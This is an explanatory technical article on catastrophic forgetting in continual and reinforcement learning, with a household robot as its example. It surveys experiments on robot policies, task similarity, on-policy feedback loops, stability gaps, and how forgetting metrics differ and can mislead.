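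Kwapong's experiments suggest that forgetting can be much worse when tasks share outputs. The networks learned to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, such as 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. Accuracy on the old pair fell by an average of 1.3 points when each pair had its own two outputs, compared with 35 points when all pairs shared two outputs. In one run with shared outputs, accuracy on the old pair dropped from 99% to about 16% as the network learned the new pair within tens of steps. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the network was probably applying the new distinction to the old digits. This fits the finding by Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues that most of the loss from task order was in the final layer.

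Features in earlier layers can also change suddenly. In *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2022) studied networks that replay stored examples while new classes of photograph arrive. Each old class forms a cluster in the network's feature space. The network can place images of a new class near or between these clusters because it hasn't yet learned features for that class. The loss then pushes the old and new classes apart. They found that much of this movement happened in the old classes, which were displaced within a few updates. Networks with a large replay memory later recovered, but those with a small one had trouble.

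To check that this displacement was harmful, they changed the loss so that the model had to distinguish incoming images only from other classes in the same batch, but still had to distinguish replayed images from all classes. With the smallest memory on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 19.7% to 35.6% without extra computation. The change also helped when new classes replaced old ones gradually, which is closer to a robot's experience. In that test, with a somewhat larger memory, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 44.5%.

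Ramasesh and colleagues looked for the layers responsible for forgetting by training networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. The layers nearest the input changed little during the second task, and freezing the lowest few hardly affected how well the network learned it. The layers nearer the output changed much more. Resetting these higher layers to their values from before the second task restored much of the accuracy on the first task, while resetting the same number of lower layers helped much less. Each task had its own output layer, which the resets left out, so output bias alone doesn't explain the result.

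#### Evidence from robot policies

Recent experiments on robots give less uniform results. A vision-language-action (VLA) model has a large backbone that processes images and instructions, and an action head that then produces movements. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the VLA model Pi0 on tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tests. They stored only ten moments from each old task, so forgetting was severe. They then combined the backbone from after training on a new task with the action head from before it, and vice versa. Both combinations did worse on the old task than the model from before that training, but better than the fully updated model. The updated backbone caused the larger drop in all four groups of tasks.

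This may be consistent with the results on image classifiers, because the backbone has many layers and its higher ones may have changed most. Freezing the backbone may still not solve the problem. Huang and colleagues tested a similar remedy on one of their action editors, which has its own visual encoder. They froze the encoder and trained the rest of the editor in two separate runs, each on a different new task. Average success on 16 earlier tasks fell from 92.5% to 7.5% in one run and 6.9% in the other. When the encoder could change too, success fell to 3.1% for both tasks. Each result comes from a single run, but together they show that changes to the part that chooses actions can destroy old skills even when the visual encoder stays fixed.

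An agent can forget a task even when the weights that choose its actions stay fixed. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) describes an agent with a world model, which predicts what will happen next, and an actor, which learns to choose actions inside those predictions. Without protection against forgetting, the agent's score on its first task fell from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27 after it learned a second. Freezing the actor while the world model kept training gave scores of 0, 0 and 0.07 in three runs, because the features the actor received had changed and its old responses no longer fitted them. Freezing the world model instead seemed to prevent the agent from learning the second task at all, though that test was a single run, stopped early.

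Training on robot data can also damage general abilities learned in pretraining. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that a model's score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training only on robot movements. The paper attributes the drop to lost visual knowledge, which may be part of the cause. But random yes-or-no answers would score far above zero, so the model may also have stopped producing usable answers.

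*Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the links between words, images and actions weaken as a policy learns new tasks. The paper shows attention maps, which indicate the parts of an image that most influence the policy, for one task before and after the policy learns another. The highlighted areas first cover the cups, the containers and the robot's gripper, but later spread into the background. The maps illustrate the idea but don't establish that this spread causes the failures on the earlier task.

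### How task similarity affects forgetting

Similar tasks can interfere with each other only slightly, even though interference grows with the overlap between inputs, as in the two-input example. Similar inputs often need similar outputs, in which case the model has little to change.

Varying the example shows how these effects combine. Suppose that $w=(1,-2)$ always solves both tasks, and rotate $x_B$ so that it makes an angle $\varphi$ with $x_A$ while keeping its length at 1. Before training on B, the model's error on B is $2\sin\varphi$, and the overlap between the inputs is $\cos\varphi$. Training on B until convergence lowers A's output by the product of the two, leaving it at

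$$1-2\sin\varphi\cos\varphi=1-\sin2\varphi.$$

A's output stays at 1 both at 0°, where the tasks are identical, and at 90°, where they have nothing in common. It falls to 0.66 at 10° or 80°, and to 0 at 45°. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) cites an earlier proof that 45° is the worst angle for two-task linear regression more generally.

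This result depends on the tasks being compatible. If the owners start wanting mugs on a shelf instead of the coffee machine, but give the same instruction in the same kitchen, the inputs are the same while the correct actions differ. No weights can be right for both tasks, so the robot has to lose the old response to learn the new one.

Several studies of neural networks also found the most forgetting at intermediate task similarity, as *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) notes. Ramasesh and colleagues got two results that initially seemed to conflict. A network that had learned to distinguish two kinds of object forgot less after learning a second pair of objects than after learning a pair of animals. But when the first task included both animals and objects, learning a new pair of objects did more harm to the old object classes than to the animals. They argue that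 nothing in the first network's training pushed it to represent animals and objects differently, so its representations of the two were only moderately different, whereas the second network had already learned to separate them. On this account, forgetting depends on how similar the tasks are in the network's own features, which depend on its earlier training.

When images from the first task were mixed into those of a dissimilar second task in varying proportions, forgetting was worst at intermediate mixtures. In another test, adding a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently and reduced later forgetting.

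Other evidence fits this pattern less well. In the component swaps by Liu and colleagues, the updated backbone did the most damage on LIBERO-10, the group of tasks with the most varied backgrounds. Forgetting may keep growing as tasks become more different, or a pretrained model may represent even these tasks as only moderately different. Four groups of tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right, especially since the groups also differ in other ways.

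In the master's thesis *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2026) found that task similarity alone had no statistically significant effect on forgetting. Agents learned to reach a goal in a network of connected points in as few steps as possible, and then learned a second such task. Forgetting varied widely over a hundred trials and seemed to depend on the tasks' complexity as well as their similarity. However, these agents stored the value of each action in a table. Unlike in a neural network, updating one value doesn't directly change the values for similar situations, so the result provides little evidence about interference through shared weights.

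## How an agent's own actions add to forgetting

So far, the household robot's owners have decided what it practises. But an agent that learns by reinforcement also shapes its own training data, because it learns only from the situations its actions lead to. Suppose an update for carrying boxes makes the robot slightly less likely to enter the kitchen. It then collects less experience there, so training does less to correct its mistakes in heating food. As heating fails more often, the robot gets less reward for going to the kitchen, and training makes it go there even less. The robot can forget how to heat food even though the house and the jobs its owners want haven't changed.

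Let $d_\theta(s)$ be the share of its time that a policy with weights $\theta$ spends in situation $s$, and let $\ell_s(\theta)$ be its loss there. Training on freshly collected data roughly minimises

$$\sum_s d_\theta(s)\,\ell_s(\theta).$$

The weights affect both the loss in each situation and how much that situation counts. As $d_\theta(s)$ approaches zero, the term for $s$ drops out of training. The drone stopped seeing its old corridors because the experimenters moved it elsewhere, whereas this agent stops seeing old situations because its policy changed. An agent that imitates a fixed set of demonstrations avoids this loop because its actions don't change the demonstrations.

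### Losing a skill before reaching the place to use it

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that already had useful skills for the later part of a task. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push another object around a wall in one episode. The pretrained policy could do the last two stages but not the first two.

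During ordinary fine-tuning, the arm lost its skills for the later stages while it was still learning the earlier ones. Success at pushing the object around the wall fell to zero within 100,000 steps, although the network still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions. When the arm reached the later stages, it had to learn them again, and overall it did hardly better than an arm trained from scratch. Another version also trained on stored states from the last two stages, with a loss that kept its outputs on those states close to the pretrained policy's. It completed all four stages in 80% of episodes, so the task was not too hard for the learner.

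A much simpler agent shows how this happens. It walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then walks left to take it home. It observes $o=-c$ on the way out and $o=c$ on the way back, where $c$ is a constant, and moves right with probability $\sigma(wo+b)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Wołczyk and colleagues first trained it on the return trip alone. If it learned to go left mainly through a negative $b$, it also goes left on the way out. Training it to go right on the way out raises $b$, which makes it less likely to go left on the way back. The further away the apple was, the less often the agent reached it early in training, and the more it forgot how to get home.

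This can happen even when the pretrained policy isn't bad at the early part of a task. In the dungeon game NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues started with a network that had imitated 115 billion moves by AutoAscend, a hand-written program. Small differences from the program added up, and the network rarely left the first level. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning then made it play worse. Penalising differences from the pretrained policy in the situations the agent currently visited raised the score from about 5,000 to over 10,000. But this penalty did little to preserve a puzzle-solving skill needed deeper in the dungeon, because the agent didn't get that far early in fine-tuning. Training on stored states from AutoAscend's games did preserve the skill.

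These experiments used fairly small networks, and the experimenters knew which skills were worth keeping. A robot that learns continuously may not have this information, and the same protections can preserve poor behaviors. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that retaining a poor pretrained policy can prevent improvement.

### Interference within a single game

An agent that learns from scratch can also damage its own earlier skills. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of connected rooms, until its score stopped rising at 6,600. They then trained a second agent with separate weights, starting every episode where the first had got stuck, and it reached scores of up to 14,500. The first agent's replay memory already contained experience from beyond that point, so a failure to explore doesn't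 explain why it got stuck. It apparently couldn't learn the later rooms without damaging the behaviour it needed to reach them.

Across the Atari games, a second agent improved the score in 75% of cases, with a median gain of 25%. Training the original agent for twice as long gave a median gain of only 3.3%. Doubling its network's size gave a median gain of 7.4% according to the main text, but no gain according to the appendix. The second agent always started from the same state, which may have made its problem easier and accounted for part of the 25% gain. When it started from a variety of states, the median gain was 11.9%.

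Fedus and colleagues also divided games into segments by score and measured how training on one segment changed prediction errors in the others. In Pong, errors generally fell across all segments. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments raised errors in the other four. A single game can therefore behave like several competing tasks, with no task labels or outside changes to mark the boundaries between them.

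Replay didn't solve this because the agent's own policy filled the memory. Early in training, the agent learned almost entirely from the first segment. Later it learned from several at once, then mainly from the latest one, and eventually its training data alternated between segments. Replay shuffled the agent's recent experience but couldn't restore situations the agent had stopped visiting.

#### A more direct test of the loop

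*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of this changing data more directly, using language models. The researchers saved the successful answers that models gave while learning from a fixed set of problems. They then trained fresh copies on the same answers, either in their original order or shuffled. The copies trained in the original order forgot more in all six comparisons. On programming problems, one model's final success rate on each problem was, on average, 12.4 points below its best on that problem, compared with 4.3 points after shuffling. However, the original order also led to higher peaks in all six comparisons and a better final score in two.

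The models originally learned with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that samples several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model has nothing to compare and learns nothing from them. On one kind of number puzzle, Shen and colleagues found that a model stopped improving as it forgot puzzles it had once solved, because it no longer produced correct answers to learn from. Replaying its past successes raised its final score from 31.8% to 58.6%. A robot that has stopped opening the microwave correctly could get stuck in the same way.

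### Value targets that keep moving

Many reinforcement-learning agents estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, meaning the total discounted reward they can expect afterwards. They usually don't wait to observe the whole total. After one step, which gives reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, they train $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a').$$

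The second term comes from a recent copy of the network, with weights $\bar\theta$, so the target depends on the network's own estimates. The reward in a stored step $(s,a,r,s')$ stays fixed, but the target changes whenever the copy changes. In imitation learning, by contrast, a stored demonstration always has the same correct action.

For example, suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for pressing the microwave's start button, and nothing for closing the door just before. With $\gamma=0.9$, the correct values are 1 for pressing the button and 0.9 for closing the door. If practice at carrying lowers the network's estimate for the button to 0.5, the target for closing the door becomes $0.9\times0.5=0.45$ once the copy updates. Replaying an accurate memory of closing the door then trains the network towards the wrong value. The error can spread to opening the door and walking to the kitchen,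 until the robot replays enough button presses to correct the button's estimate.

Agents usually compute their learning targets from a copy of the network that they hold fixed for a while, which slows the spread of errors. Fedus and colleagues measured interference between game segments while the copy was fixed, so moving targets can't have caused the increases in error they found. In normal training, interference corrupts the value estimates, and the targets then pass the errors on. Fedus and colleagues also suggest that feedback between learning and data collection explains why replay works less well in reinforcement learning than in ordinary supervised learning.

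Experiments on a real robot are consistent with this account. In *CIDER*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught a robot six tasks in turn, including inserting a plug into a socket and hanging up a toothbrush. With ordinary online reinforcement learning, the robot forgot earlier tasks, and adding stored steps from those tasks to the training data helped only slightly. Their method learned values only from the current task. For earlier tasks, it used distillation, training the policy to match a frozen copy of itself in stored situations, so those targets stayed fixed while the robot learned the new task. With this method, the robot finished with 100% success on all six tasks. The method differs from plain replay in other ways, so this result doesn't prove that moving targets caused the forgetting. It also relies on known task boundaries to decide when to freeze the policy.

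### How long tasks magnify small losses

A small loss of accuracy at each step can make a long task likely to fail. If every one of $n$ steps must succeed, and each does so independently with probability $p$, the task succeeds with probability $p^n$. The table uses 50 steps, the average length of a demonstration in ALFRED, the simulated household benchmark used for Kim and colleagues' agent. The last column gives the chance that eight separate attempts all fail, in which case a method like GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

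| Accuracy per step | Task success over 50 steps | Chance that eight attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.1% |
| 98% | 36% | 3% |
| 97% | 22% | 14% |
| 95% | 8% | 53% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 96% |

A fall in the success rate per step from 99% to 97% removes almost two-thirds of successful episodes, though it may look minor in a test of single actions. A further fall to 90% removes nearly all the rest, so the agent loses most of its chances to relearn the task from reward.

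Real steps aren't independent, though, and a robot can undo some of its mistakes. *Vision-Language Navigation* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2021) classes ALFRED among tasks whose instructions specify goals but not a detailed route, so a wrong turn doesn't necessarily make the agent fail. If an agent with 97% accuracy per step recovers from half its mistakes without using extra steps, only 1.5% of steps cause failure, and it completes about 47% of tasks instead of 22%.

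Some mistakes make further mistakes more likely. A robot that drops a mug behind the counter may face a view it has never trained on, so its next action is more likely to be wrong. The NetHack network's small departures from AutoAscend had a similar effect, keeping it from reaching the levels where it could have used the behavior it had copied.

Average accuracy per step is a poor measure of how much of a long skill remains, because forgetting can concentrate all the errors in one essential action. A robot that does 49 steps of a 50-step heating task correctly but has forgotten how to switch on the microwave has 98% accuracy per step and fails the task every time. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the same accuracy would give a 36% success rate (0.98^50). If errors instead cluster in a few episodes, the agent can complete more tasks than this formula predicts.

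### The case that an agent's own data reduce forgetting

Data are on-policy if the agent's current policy produced them. Such data drive the loop described above, but several studies suggest that they can also protect old skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned language models and a VLA model either by imitation or by on-policy reinforcement learning. They trained the VLA model to pick up a can in simulation, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. When both methods reached the same success on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities.

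Their explanation is that on-policy learning makes successful actions the policy already takes more likely, so the policy changes less. Suppose a robot grips a mug by the handle in 50% of attempts, by the rim in 10%, and misses in the other 40%. Keeping only its successes in the same proportions gives a policy that uses the handle five times out of six and the rim once. A demonstrator who always uses the rim would instead train the robot to abandon the handle. Both new policies always succeed, but the second is much further from the original $\pi_0$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance:

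$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The divergence is $\ln(1/0.6)\approx0.51$ for the first policy and $\ln(1/0.1)\approx2.30$ for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, among policies that always succeed, the one obtained by keeping only the successes has the smallest divergence. They also proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward converges to the closest successful policy that the model can represent. One condition is that the set of possible policies is convex, which is generally not true of deep networks.

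In a small image-classification experiment, the KL divergence on the new task, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The version above, which runs in the opposite direction, explained 93%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58% in the small experiment, even when each change was weighted by its estimated importance to the old task. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the training labels to keep the divergence as small as possible, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that staying close to the original policy is what limits forgetting, and that using on-policy data is one way to stay close.

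*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found less forgetting with on-policy data, except in one case. The researchers represented a policy as a curve with peaks at the behaviours it favours. If the policy had only one peak, learning something new meant moving it, and reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than imitation. With separate peaks for old and new behaviour, reinforcement learning could move the new peak and leave the old one almost unchanged. They argue that large language models are closer to the second case.

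Some of the reported advantage may come from poorly chosen training settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated several of the comparisons on language models. In one, imitation with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but preserved 9.27 more points on earlier abilities. In another, from Chen and colleagues, well-tuned imitation matched reinforcement learning on the new task with almost no forgetting. On-policy training still helped on legal exam questions, where a method that learned from demonstrations using the model's own answers gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4. Ordinary imitation gained 23.3 and lost 9.9, even after tuning for both learning and retention.

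### When each effect should dominate

The language-model experiments leave out an important effect, which is that a robot's actions determine which situations it faces next. In those experiments, the model's answers change during training, but its questions come from a fixed set. On-policy learning can keep a robot's behaviour close to the original in the situations it visits without protecting its behaviour elsewhere. In NetHack, for example, a penalty applied in the situations the agent was currently visiting failed to preserve the puzzle skill.

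On-policy data also do not prevent forgetting in small networks that learn from scratch. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to park in spaces at four angles, one angle after another. An on-policy agent's success on earlier angles fell by an average of about 90 percentage points. When the angles alternated at random, similar agents could learn all four about as well as they learned each separately, so the networks had enough capacity for all four.

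An off-policy agent, which reuses experience from older versions of its policy, kept its first parking skill for longer. It trained on each parking angle for 500,000 steps, and its memory held the last million steps. The skill began to fade at about 1.25 million steps, when new data had replaced half of the data from the first angle. This shows that keeping old data can matter more than whether the new data are on-policy. However, the policy's own choices didn't cause this forgetting, because Nolle and colleagues, not the agent, changed the angle.

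The large pretrained robot policies in *Simple Recipe Works* forgot little even though they learned on-policy without access to old data. They succeeded in 56% to 83% of attempts at the new tasks before training on them, so they could improve by making actions they already took more likely. The robot arm in the four-stage task couldn't do the first two stages at all, and it had to change its behaviour a great deal before it could practise its old skills.

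| Study | Ability on the new task at the start | Access to old situations | Old skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wołczyk and colleagues, four-stage robot arm | None on the first two stages | Only after learning the first two stages | Lost |
| Nolle and colleagues, on-policy parking | Little | None | Mostly lost |
| Nolle and colleagues, off-policy parking | Little | Stored data, until new data replaced it | Kept, then lost |
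| *Simple Recipe Works*, pretrained robot policies | 56% to 83% success | None | Mostly kept |

On-policy data should therefore help most when a broadly pretrained policy already succeeds fairly often and needs only a small change. The loop should do more harm when the policy must change a lot, when it stays away from old situations for a long time, or when it relies on value estimates that its own updates distort. These conditions come from comparing different studies. *Simple Recipe Works* found that forgetting increased significantly without the large pretrained model, without on-policy learning, or when training wasn't restricted to a small set of added weights, so on-policy data alone doesn't explain its result.

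Both effects can also occur in the same model. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, a pretrained language model with eight billion weights improved at mathematics through on-policy learning, but its final success rate on each problem was on average 17.5 points below its best. Replaying the model's own earlier successes reduced that gap to 4.5 points and raised its final score from 34.4% to 41.3%.

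## How forgetting is measured

An experimenter measures forgetting by testing old skills again after later training. Suppose a robot learns $K$ tasks one after another. After each task, the experimenter tests it on every task so far and records $c(i,k)$, the success rate on task $i$ after training up to task $k$. The success rate is the share of test episodes in which the robot completes the whole task. For a robot that learns to heat food, then carry boxes, then wipe tables, the scores might look like this:

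| | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task 1, heating** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Task 2, carrying** | | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Task 3, wiping** | | | 0.7 |

Each row shows how later training affected one skill. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, also tested their networks on tasks the networks hadn't yet been trained on. Those tests fill in the empty cells and show whether earlier learning helps with later tasks. Papers differ on the order of the two indices, so readers need to check which one refers to the test.

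The final average is the mean of the last column:

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}c(i,K)=\frac{0.3+0.6+0.7}{3}\approx0.53.$$

The final average shows how capable the robot is at the end, but not whether a low score comes from forgetting or from poor learning. An average over stages also includes the earlier tests. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) takes the mean of all the scores in the triangle, which is 0.63 here. This is higher than the final average because it still counts the 0.9 the robot once scored at heating.

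### Measuring the drop

Negative backward transfer (NBT) compares a task's score just after learning with its score in every later test:

$$\mathrm{NBT}_i=\frac{1}{K-i}\sum_{k=i+1}^{K}\big[c(i,i)-c(i,k)\big].$$

The heating score was 0.4 below its starting value in the first later test and 0.6 below it in the second, so heating's NBT is 0.5. The carrying score fell by 0.2 in its only later test, so carrying's NBT is 0.2. Wiping has no later test, so it has no NBT. The mean NBT for heating and carrying is 0.35.

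*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines the overall NBT as a mean over all $K$ tasks, but the formula for the last task divides by zero. In the example, counting that task as zero gives $0.7/3\approx0.23$, while leaving it out gives 0.35 for the same robot performance. Researchers therefore need to state which convention they use. The choice matters most in short sequences, because counting the last task as zero lowers NBT by a third with three tasks but by only a tenth with ten.

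Other measures use only the last column and the starting scores. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define backward transfer as the mean of $c(i,K)-c(i,i)$ over every task except the last, so forgetting makes it negative. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) also averages over earlier tasks only. Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, reverse the sign but average over all tasks, so the last one always contributes zero. *The CLEAR Benchmark* uses "backward transfer" to mean the plain mean of the scores in later tests. In the example, this is 0.47, which is positive even though the robot has lost part of two skills.

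A skill can also improve after its own training ends and then decline. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, therefore measure forgetting from the best earlier score:

$$f_i=\max_{k<K}c(i,k)-c(i,K).$$

If a first task scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as the network learns four tasks, forgetting is 0.3 when measured from the best score and 0.2 when measured from the starting score. Negative backward transfer (NBT), which averages the drop from the starting score across the three later tests, is only 0.07 because the early improvement cancels part of the later loss. Measuring from the best score can overstate forgetting. If a robot's true success rate stays at 0.7, the best of several short tests will usually come out above 0.7, so the measure tends to be positive even when performance hasn't changed.

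| Measure | Value for the three-task example |
|---|---|
| Final average | 0.53 |
| Average over all stages | 0.63 |
| NBT, leaving out the last task | 0.35 |
| NBT, counting the last task as zero | 0.23 |
| Forgetting from the best earlier score | 0.40 |
| Backward transfer, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | −0.40 |
| Forgetting, *Continual World* | 0.27 |
| Backward transfer, *The CLEAR Benchmark* | 0.47 |

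### How the averages can mislead

A policy that scores zero in every test has an NBT of zero, the same as one that learned every task perfectly and kept them all. Liu and colleagues report a milder case on ten long manipulation tasks with replay, where a recurrent policy had an NBT of 0.16 and a transformer policy had 0.32. By this measure, the recurrent policy forgot half as much, but it also learned less, with an average success of 0.16 while training on each new task, compared with 0.48 for the transformer. A combined score, which averages success during training with success in later tests, was 0.08 for the recurrent policy and 0.32 for the transformer.

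NBT is therefore meaningful only alongside a success rate. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (Lei, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports it with the final average. Chaudhry and colleagues measure failure to learn separately, as "intransigence", which is the accuracy of a jointly trained network on the newest task minus the accuracy of the sequential learner. If joint training reached 0.9 on wiping, for example, the robot in the table would have an intransigence of 0.2.

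The name "forward transfer" also covers several quantities. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use it for a network's accuracy on a task before training on it, minus the accuracy of an untrained network. For Liu and colleagues, it is average success during training on the task, so a fast learner scores well even if earlier tasks gave it no help. *Continual World* compares the learner with one that starts from scratch. If $A$ is the learner's average success during training and $A_0$ is the average for the one that started from scratch, forward transfer is

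$$\frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

With $A=0.6$ and $A_0=0.5$, it is 0.2, meaning that earlier learning closed a fifth of the remaining gap to perfect success.

NBT also penalises policies that learned well. A fall from 90% to zero adds 0.9 and a fall from 40% to zero adds 0.4, though both skills are gone. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* proposes dividing each drop by $c(i,i)$, so that complete forgetting always equals 1. In one of its tests with very little replay, a large pretrained policy had an NBT of 0.77 and a small policy trained from scratch had 0.34. The large policy had averaged 85% success and the small one 37%, so each had lost roughly nine-tenths of what it had learned. But division makes the measure erratic for tasks the robot barely learned. A rise from 10% to 50% counts as −4, which could outweigh the complete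 loss of three other skills. Tasks with a starting score of zero have to be left out.

Any average over tasks can hide one lost skill. A robot with ten skills has a final average of 0.9 if it succeeds 90% of the time at each, and also if it does nine perfectly and can no longer heat food. NBT averages over time as well, so it can understate a loss that comes late. If heating falls from 0.9 to zero just after the second of ten tasks and stays there, its NBT is 0.9. If it stays at 0.9 until the last task and then falls to zero, its NBT is only 0.1, although the robot ends up equally unable to heat food. The full table, or at least the lowest score in its last column, would show that heating was lost, whenever it happened.

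### Sharp drops between tests

Tests at the end of training on each task can miss large temporary losses. Suppose an agent's score on heating falls from 0.9 to 0.1 soon after it starts training on carrying, then recovers to 0.5 by the end. These tests would record only the 0.9 and the 0.5.

In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) looked for drops in accuracy by testing image classifiers after every update. An evaluator separate from the learner ran these tests, using 1,000 images per task. When a new task began, networks with replay quickly lost much of their accuracy on old tasks, then regained at least part of it. De Lange and colleagues named this temporary drop the stability gap.

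They also proposed measures of the worst performance. The average minimum accuracy takes each earlier task's lowest score since the network finished learning it, then averages over those tasks:

$$\text{min-ACC}=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\min_{n}A_i(n),$$

where $A_i(n)$ is the accuracy on task $i$ after update $n$, and $k$ is the current task. Worst-case accuracy combines this with accuracy on the current task, giving every task equal weight. A third measure, windowed forgetting, finds the largest fall in accuracy within any run of $w$ consecutive tests. It doesn't depend on task boundaries, so it also suits a task-free stream.

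The minimum accuracy measured depended heavily on how often the network was tested. On handwritten digits, it averaged 73% with a test after every update, but 91% with a test every 100 updates. The gap also appeared when the network saw each image only once. On the digits, accuracy fell by nearly 40 points within ten updates in the worst case, while the usual end-of-task measure showed about 5 points of forgetting. On CIFAR-10, the final average accuracy was 41.8%, but accuracy on every earlier task had dropped to zero at some point.

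Stability gaps occur because the loss on a skill the network has already learned has a gradient close to zero. When a new task begins, the stored examples therefore add almost nothing to the update. They counteract forgetting only after the old loss has risen, so the recovery is partly relearning. Weight penalties and distillation have the same weakness, because the network still matches its saved weights or outputs at the first update, so the penalty has no gradient. De Lange and colleagues found stability gaps with both kinds of method. They excluded methods that freeze the parts of the network used for old tasks, because those skills can't change.

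#### Better replay doesn't remove the gap

De Lange and colleagues found the gap even when the learner could replay every past example from memory. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) also reports severe drops when the training loss includes all the old data. It argues that avoiding the drop would also save computation, since preventing forgetting seems easier than relearning afterwards.

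Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents that balance a simulated pole. Their three tasks had the same physics and rewards, but each multiplied the four numbers describing the state by a different orthogonal matrix. This changes the network's input for a given situation while preserving the distances between situations. Across 50 runs per algorithm, all four algorithms showed a sharp drop on an earlier task after at least one switch, followed by partial or complete recovery. The agents kept practising every task they had met, with equal data from each, so lack of access to old situations can't explain these drops.

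Pusch and colleagues also tested weights along a straight line between those at the end of one task and those at the end of the next. For two algorithms, performance on the first task stayed almost constant along the line on average, even though it had dropped during training, so the optimiser had missed a path that avoided most of the drop. For the other two, performance also fell along the straight line. Including all the old tasks in the loss therefore isn't enough to prevent these drops, because the path the weights take during training also matters.

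These experiments switched tasks abruptly, but a household's needs may change more gradually. Similar tasks seem to cause smaller gaps. De Lange and colleagues trained networks on three sets of digits, rotating each set further than the last. When they increased the rotation between sets from 10° to 80°, the final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 points, but the average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

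*Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) notes that researchers have also found stability gaps in large language models. It proposes a modified update rule because many existing remedies need extra modules or task information, which makes them impractical for lightweight, task-free online learning.

#### Why a brief drop matters for a robot in use

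A robot that acts while it learns has to use its current weights, even when its performance on a skill has temporarily dropped. If someone asks for soup during a drop, the robot may spill it, and recovering the skill a minute later doesn't undo the spill. In reinforcement learning, failures during the drop also enter the training data. De Lange and colleagues warn that someone who controls the data could deliberately trigger drops by changing the task suddenly.

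The risk is much smaller for a robot that trains overnight and passes a test before it uses the new weights. The performance of the intermediate versions doesn't matter to its owners, because the robot never uses them.

Measuring the gap on a physical robot is slow. Testing ten skills with 20 one-minute episodes each takes more than three hours, which is too long to repeat after every update. Pusch and colleagues could test every 15 steps early in each task because their simulator needed little compute. De Lange and colleagues suggest testing a snapshot of the network on a separate computer while training continues.

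Smaller tests take less compute but exaggerate the drops. On the digits, the worst drop within ten updates averaged 18 points with the full test set and 25 points with 100 images per task. The worst drop across many noisy tests is partly luck, as is the best earlier score.

### Why accuracy on the next sample is a poor guide

Researchers can also score a model on a stream by having it predict new data before training on them, as Ghunaim and colleagues did. The running average of correct predictions, often called online accuracy, needs no task boundaries or separate test set.

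Neighbouring samples often have the same correct answer, so a program can be highly accurate without being able to do anything useful. For example, if the correct action for a robot changes once every 20 camera frames, a program that ignores the camera and repeats the last correct action would be right 95% of the time.

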